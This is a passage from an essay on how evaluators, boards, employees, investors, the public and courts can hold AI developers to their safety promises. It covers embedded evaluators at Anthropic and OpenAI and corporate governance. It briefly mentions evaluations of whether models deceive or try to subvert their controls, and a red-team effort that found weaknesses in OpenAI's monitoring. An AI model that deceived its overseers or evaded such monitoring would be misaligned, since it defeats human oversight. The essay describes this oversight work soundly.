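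The public still had to trust METR about much of this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report depended substantially on private evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence out of the report.

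In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described the terms of their review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called it relatively lightweight because they had based it only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may write more gently, and readers can't tell whether the company blocked an earlier review.

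Who picks the evidence also matters a great deal. Suppose a developer promises to monitor all its training runs but fails to monitor 10 of the 200 it carries out in a month. A reviewer who examines 20 random runs has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the developer picks the 20 and leaves out the unmonitored runs, the chance is zero, however skilled the reviewer is. The reviewer needs either the right to choose which runs to examine or enough access to notice what the developer left out.

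### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to have that kind of access. In the September pledge, Amodei gave them the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", reporting incidents and helping to assess how the company trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full.

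On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic has given them equipment and desks in its offices. The announcement came about a month after the pledge, which is quick for an arrangement that gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets.

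Three weeks later METR published two documents based on much deeper access than it had for its earlier reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had meant as an early warning. Five days after that, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company may have been about to do so anyway, but continuing to deny it would have been awkward after its own evaluator had said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed.

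The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research by October. It also shows the limits of the access. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

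METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say which of them rested on withheld evidence. This is much better than publishing nothing. But METR also said that much of the withheld evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where other experts might have disagreed.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair and hard to counter, since a developer that wants the whole field to slow down shouldn't publish instructions for speeding up. One solution would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence and say whether it agrees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has had early talks with Hugging Face.

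### OpenAI's narrower programme

In his post of 12 September, Altman also spoke of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". He set no date and didn't define the phrase, so his statement was looser than Amodei's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which is much broader. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and also approves the individual staff members. OpenAI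 covers computing costs but isn't paying Transluce.

The restriction on publishing may matter more than the restrictions on access. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce is allowed to publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. During a crunch period, the models that matter most are probably those the developer has not released. If Transluce found that one of them was deceiving its developers, it could warn the committee but not the public.

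Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. Apollo had already proposed a method for this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes specific claims about safety and evaluators try to prove or disprove them. At OpenAI, the claims include that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims are far easier to check than a general assurance that OpenAI takes alignment seriously.

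Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

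That last right is more useful than it may look. A developer may have a good reason to refuse once, but readers would probably draw their own conclusions from a report listing nine refusals.

The two remaining assessors have different jobs. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also plan to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In the autumn, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get round it, and METR's *Updates* records that they found several new weaknesses. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it won't tell the public much about whether OpenAI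 keeps its word.

| Check | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the White House commitments | Nobody: anyone can do it | What companies publish | Everything |
| Tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 | OpenAI, by agreement with the testers | Early versions and release candidates | In OpenAI's own documents, what OpenAI includes |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
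| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | METR's conclusions, with redacted evidence |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individuals | A handful of models and selected tests | Results for released models only |

Critics quickly compared this with what Altman had said. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher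 whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce says it and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord. He also thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman promised, which seems right. Altman gave no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep the promise, but a company that meant to do so could easily have said so in its announcement, which mentioned the accord but not the post.

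Transluce's staff were due to begin in early December. So far, METR's team at Anthropic is the only embedded group that has clearly started work and published something.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people and no power over Anthropic except what Anthropic chooses to give it.

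METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about a threshold. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it reaches a conclusion that would seriously hurt the company. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which should help with staffing, though six people are still not many for a company with thousands of employees.

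More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to set a standard. It argues that evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on what they find, and have no other significant business with the developer. It also argues that developers should embed several organisations and let them say openly where they disagree.

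Accenture may have trouble meeting the condition about other business. It earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, and in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two firms each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in a partnership has a reason not to damage it. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. A simple improvement would be for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a third party to assign evaluators to them.

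Outside checks are also slow, which is probably the most serious difficulty in a crunch period. On 5 November, METR published its view of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. A developer that has to make decisions within weeks could train, use and replace a model in that time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Quarterly reports alone would be too slow. If a developer broke a promise on a random day, the next report would be six or seven weeks away on average, even if the evaluators noticed the breach at once and needed no time to write.

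An evaluator who can raise an alarm the same day would close most of that gap, if someone who hears it can make the developer stop. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't order either company to do anything. They can complain to executives and directors and, within limits, tell the public.

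## What boards, employees, investors and the public can do about a breach

An evaluator who finds a breach can report it to the developer's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal would affect the chief executive personally, while a small fine barely affects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Employees can also punish a breach by leaving, investors by withholding money, and the public by buying from another company or pressing politicians to act.

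A group can enforce a promise only if its members learn of the breach, have something the developer needs, and want to use it as leverage. In the best-known test so far, most employees and the main investors sided with the chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost

Altman said in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, and he was legally correct. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and the non-profit's directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that these directors had to pursue safe AGI for the benefit of humanity and apparently owed investors nothing. OpenAI advised investors in the subsidiary to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had nevertheless committed up to $13 billion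 and owned 49% of the subsidiary.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND.

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had heard the news only minutes before the public, said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return.

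OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new research team.

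On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. On Wednesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo stepped down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

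The directors had all the legal power they needed, but 91% of the staff were threatening to leave. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering them jobs. Employees also had a financial interest in the outcome through their claim on part of the subsidiary's profits. If the board had held out, it might have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The episode is a poor test of whether a board can enforce a safety promise, because the board did not accuse Altman of breaking one. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety played at least some part in the board's decision. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over her paper, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives, or may simply have disliked him. The board's announcement gave employees who cared about OpenAI's promises little to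 rally behind. A board that could point to a specific broken promise, confirmed by an outside evaluator, might keep more of its staff.

Fried and Reiter argue that when OpenAI's directors removed Altman, they endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it accepted independent directors to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors tried to stop sales in territories that Israel controls. A year later, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the rights to sell there for as long as he liked. At OpenAI, Altman returned, most of the directors who had removed him left, and Murati and Sutskever later founded competing companies.

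The claim that the board made matters worse by firing Altman is hard to test, because nobody knows how safely OpenAI would have behaved if the board had kept him. But a failed dismissal leaves a chief executive in a stronger position, and directors who remember 2023 will hesitate before trying again. Altman's assurance in June 2023 that the board could fire him therefore offered less protection by December than it had seemed to, although the board's legal power had not changed.

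### Who can overrule OpenAI's management now

OpenAI first planned to restructure so that its non-profit would give up control of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, it kept the non-profit in charge. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own 47%.

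The Foundation appoints every director of the company. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. On safety and security, the charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, and protects them from liability for doing so.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a dangerous model. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't sit on the company's board. The committee also receives Transluce's findings about unreleased models.

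The committee's power to refuse is, on paper, a stronger check than any promise in OpenAI's safety framework. If management interprets an ambiguous threshold in its own favour, the committee can refuse without having to prove that anyone broke the rules. It doesn't seem to have announced a refusal so far. Management may take the committee's advice before it needs to refuse, or the committee may never have seriously objected.

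Fried worries instead about investors. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's directors could still do them great harm because the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. That freedom is an advantage for people who want somebody to enforce OpenAI's promises, provided the directors are willing to use it.

There are reasons to doubt that they are. Fried says Altman selected the current board, though D'Angelo, who voted with the majority in 2023, is still there. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. The Foundation's directors therefore mostly supervise themselves. Fried also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement so it could sell shares at a better price.

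### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, while the seven co-founders have most of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. They should therefore find it easier than most directors to support an expensive pause.

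The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That distinction matters in a crunch period because the trustees may have to judge within days whether a technical argument for carrying on is sound.

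Anthropic's trust would have to act mainly through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic denies in its IPO filing that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust can also block some major decisions, under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed.

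The trust can be entitled to a majority of board seats without having a majority of votes. A forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), used the company's legal documents to work out the position in early October. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of its four had been empty since May. The other six directors were three trust appointees, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. If the trust's appointees had disagreed with the other three about a pause, the vote would have been tied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the empty seat.

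The co-founders' power comes from a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and issuing more shares can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It disappears only after the number of founders still in the group, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 10% of the company.

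Because shareholders can't vote the founders out under this arrangement, the founders can more easily keep an expensive promise, such as a pause, or break one, whatever shareholders think. Founder control therefore makes *V*, the self-respect that the decision-makers would lose by breaking a promise, much more important than it would be at an ordinary company.

The trust could resist the founders, but perhaps not for long. Fried said in June that a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, and thought this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable because the trustees would avoid going too far. The forum analysis found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and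 that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

Anthropic's employees vote through a special class of shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Anthropic says they cover only "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right that overruling the trust is one of them, the outcome of a serious dispute between the trust and the founders would depend on the staff. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees would be unwise to assume that Anthropic's staff would not do the same.

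| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Who chooses those guardians | The Foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| What ordinary shareholders can do | Remove a few directors, whom the Foundation then replaces | Generally nothing that the founders oppose |
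| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Management or the board; the trust's own powers are partly undisclosed |
| Who can overrule the guardians | The attorneys general, in some circumstances | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The trust has already had one chance to defend a promise to pause, because Anthropic's old policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and no trustee objected publicly. Some may have objected in private, or they may have agreed with the change, as several outside experts did.

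### What employees know and what they can say

Employees are better placed than any outsider to notice a breach because they know which tests the company skipped and whether a training run really stopped. The public learned from insiders that OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI had not received the computing power it expected. A developer that can keep its staff quiet therefore greatly reduces *q*, the chance that others detect a breach.

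In the May 2024 Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned by working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

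Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within about a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

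OpenAI gave way quickly, but this was an unusually easy case for its critics. They had the contract in writing, nearly everyone thought the clause was unfair, and the company lost little by dropping it. A developer would lose far more by pausing training, and the evidence of a breach would probably be much less clear.

Agreements like this can suppress a lot of information even if a few people resist them. Suppose ten employees know about a broken promise and each independently has a 20% chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If the threat of losing their shares cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone speaks out falls to 18%. Even without an explicit ban, employees who expect their shares to become very valuable may stay quiet to avoid damaging the company.

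On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

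Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from making the company look powerful. This makes his warning more believable than one from someone with a large stake in Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so he was unlikely to be promoting OpenAI.

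However, Coxon didn't report a breach. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared it would cut corners later under the pressure to race. His resignation was evidence about *G*, the gain from breaking a promise in a crunch period.

The reply from inside Anthropic may have been more informative than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said Coxon was correct and the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had earlier insisted that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were very clear. To Anthropic's credit, a senior employee could agree with Coxon in public and apparently expected to keep his job. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon's announcement, but the timing doesn't show that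 one led to the other.

A single resignation gives outsiders information, but the developer loses little labour. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. No group on that scale seems to have threatened to leave because a developer weakened a safety promise, and such a threat would be harder to organise. The OpenAI staff wanted to protect a business in which they had a stake, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Staff who left over safety would put their own shares at risk, and most of the employers eager to hire them would be rivals that might have made weaker promises.

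Employees who stay also have some power. More than a thousand signed the July statement in favour of tools for slowing down, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers in the middle of a race. A smaller group could, for example, threaten to refuse work on one training run until it had the promised safeguards. That would be easier to sustain than a mass resignation, and the developer could end it by adding the safeguards.

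### What a rising share price says about a pause

Investors helped to reverse Altman's dismissal even though they had no control over OpenAI's board. Microsoft put pressure on the board by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights. A large partner may still have a lot of influence if Anthropic depends on its money or computers.

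Anthropic doesn't urgently need money. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sale then raised up to $81 billion more. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and together these would cover at most about a quarter of that. Revenue will pay for some of the rest, but if Anthropic has to sell more shares, future investors could penalize it for decisions they dislike.

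Investors didn't seem to dislike the six-week delay in training that Amodei announced on 30 November. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that day. This is decent evidence that investors won't always punish a developer for slowing down. Even if other factors were lifting the price, the announcement did not cause enough panic to outweigh them.

But rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic's models were more powerful than they had realised. If the delay lowered the price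 by 2% and the rumours raised it by 9%, the overall rise would look about the same as if investors had welcomed the delay.

Investors might also have valued the lower risk of a disaster, but this can hardly explain the whole rise. Suppose they saw a 10% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless. For safety alone to justify a 7% higher price, the announcement would have had to cut that chance to below 4%. It's hard to believe anyone expected that much from six weeks of work and some staff transfers.

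Investors may also have seen the delay as good publicity that would do Anthropic little harm, since the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that it sets the company back by only days. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it would otherwise lose to its rivals. People who bought shares on that basis might react very differently to a year-long pause. A longer delay, announced on a day without other important news, would be a better test of how investors react, especially if Anthropic's share price were compared with those of its competitors.

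Even a clear reward for this delay would be weak evidence about whether investors punish broken promises, because Anthropic had not promised to delay this model. A fall in price after a developer abandoned an inconvenient safeguard would be more relevant. But a rise seems at least as likely, because dropping a safeguard can bring in revenue sooner.

### Does the public punish broken promises?

Fearon's idea of audience costs depends on the public caring about the difference between an empty threat and no threat. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to send troops to push back the invaders but never sent them.

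The United States did nothing in both versions, so any difference in the answers came from the empty threat. Of the people who read that the president had always meant to stay out, 33% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. This gap of 16 percentage points was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down. Many respondents who objected worried about the reputation of the country or its leader.

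Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard challenged the importance of this effect in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). They studied real international crises since 1945 and found little sign that fear of a public penalty had decided what leaders did. Leaders usually avoided clear threats to keep their options open. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words. When they did care about national honour, they often did so whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat.

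The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can appear in an experiment where the president always makes a clear threat and still be rare in practice if presidents avoid making such threats. Tomz's results are also consistent with Snyder and Borghard's point about policy, since the share of people who disapproved of staying out in itself was twice the share added by the empty threat.

Both of Snyder and Borghard's main reasons apply well to AI developers. Most safety frameworks leave enough to judgement, and contain enough escape clauses, that the public would struggle to identify an empty promise. And when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even some of the company's harsh critics thought the old policy unworkable, which must have reduced the penalty for abandoning it.

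In other respects, developers should have even less to fear than presidents. Tomz told his respondents exactly what the president had promised and what happened next, whereas a developer's breach may happen inside a data centre, where the public can't see it. The public also can't vote out Amodei or Altman as it can a president, and people who disapprove of a company in a survey may keep using its products because they work well. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. He found this growth disappointing, but attributed the shortfall mainly to the quality of the company's models relative to its rivals', not to customers' anger about a promise it had dropped in February.

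A developer, however, depends on some small audiences much more than a president does. A few hundred researchers could seriously weaken it by refusing to work there, and they follow its promises far more closely than most voters follow foreign policy. They can also leave at any time, while voters have to wait for an election. Tomz found that the penalty was especially clear among politically active citizens, which somewhat supports the idea that attentive people matter most. But no experiment on a president's threats can show how many researchers would give up a well-paid job over a broken safety promise.

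Anthropic faced unusually organised public criticism on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". About 90 people are listed as signatories, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

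The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include researchers who want to stop AI development and people who want it to go as fast as possible. A few run or helped to found other AI companies, and may have been glad to see a competitor embarrassed.

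The charge about the pledges is partly fair, but "quietly" is wrong for the most important change, which Anthropic announced openly. It better describes some of the smaller changes of 2025.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. Twelve days later, Amodei proposed a waiting period, which Nolan describes as a way to address some of the critics' concerns. But Amodei still rejected a complete pause, so he conceded nothing to the signatories who want one.

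The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. It appeared too late to put off many investors, and a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading didn't stop the sale either. The criticism may have influenced Amodei's November announcement, but he would have had other reasons for making it, including the safety problems he described. The effect on recruitment could be larger and would take longer to appear.

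The signatories singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", though they accused its rivals of racing too. A company that had promised much less would have given them less to complain about. If the public mostly punishes inconsistency, a developer can avoid the penalty either by keeping its promises or by making only vague ones. Critics who want better conduct would need to press at least as hard on developers that have never promised to pause.

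## When courts and regulators can enforce a statement

A court can order a developer that breaks a promise to pay or to stop, while customers and voters can only take their money or support elsewhere. But publishing a safety statement doesn't by itself make it legally binding. To get a court to act, someone has to show that the statement was part of a contract, limited the use of charitable money, misled customers or investors, or came under a law written for AI developers.

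### Contracts

Normally, only someone who made an agreement with the developer can sue for breach of contract. They have to show that each side gave or promised something, that the developer broke the agreement and, if they want damages, that the breach cost them money. A pledge on a website is usually not a contract, because its readers give nothing in return.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract, if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's promise to pause might try this argument. But the engineer would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy that Anthropic could amend, and show how much money they lost. Nobody seems to have brought such a case.

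A developer that wants to bind itself can sign an agreement with someone who can enforce it. OpenAI did something close to this in October 2025, when it wanted California not to oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments, which include letting the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halt a release. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This makes the agreement a much firmer commitment than OpenAI's safety framework, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

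But the memorandum does not require the committee to halt a dangerous model. OpenAI agreed that the committee would keep its power, but also that the attorney general would get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so the company might argue that it can make such a change as long as it gives notice. The memorandum also sets no fine. If OpenAI broke it, the state would have to ask the court to order compliance.

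The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish its 2018 Charter, which it describes as the principles that the company "will use to execute the Mission". One of those principles is a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A court might decide that OpenAI agreed only to publish the text, and the promise is still vague about when it applies. But California's lawyers could argue that the agreement makes the promise binding, which no one else can do.

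California and Delaware got these terms because OpenAI needed them to accept its restructuring plan. Delaware reviewed the plan for over a year before saying it had no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the company's charitable mission. A state has much less leverage over a developer that isn't asking for its approval.

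### OpenAI's charitable purpose and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. The state's attorney general usually enforces this duty, because donors often have no right to sue. The plaintiff must show that the assets came with a charitable purpose and that the people in charge used them for something else. A court can then block a planned deal or order them to return the assets. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition asking California's attorney general to bring such a case and halt the restructuring, but he negotiated the memorandum instead.

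Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly by turning a non-profit into a profit-making business. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to reject his claims, but only because he had sued too late. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that they didn't get past the first question on the verdict form.

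The jury's decision was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed both claims because they were filed too late. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult.

The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its founding promises, or that a court would refuse to enforce them. It does show that a time limit, here three years, can make such promises hard to enforce. When a company moves away from a promise in small steps, there may never be an obvious day of breach. A critic who sues after the first step has a weak case, but by the time the pattern is clear, the deadline may have passed.

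Musk was also an awkward plaintiff because he owns a rival company. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire its employees to build a competing business, and that this should count against him. The jury didn't need to decide that point, and it wouldn't arise if an attorney general brought the case.

### Misleading customers

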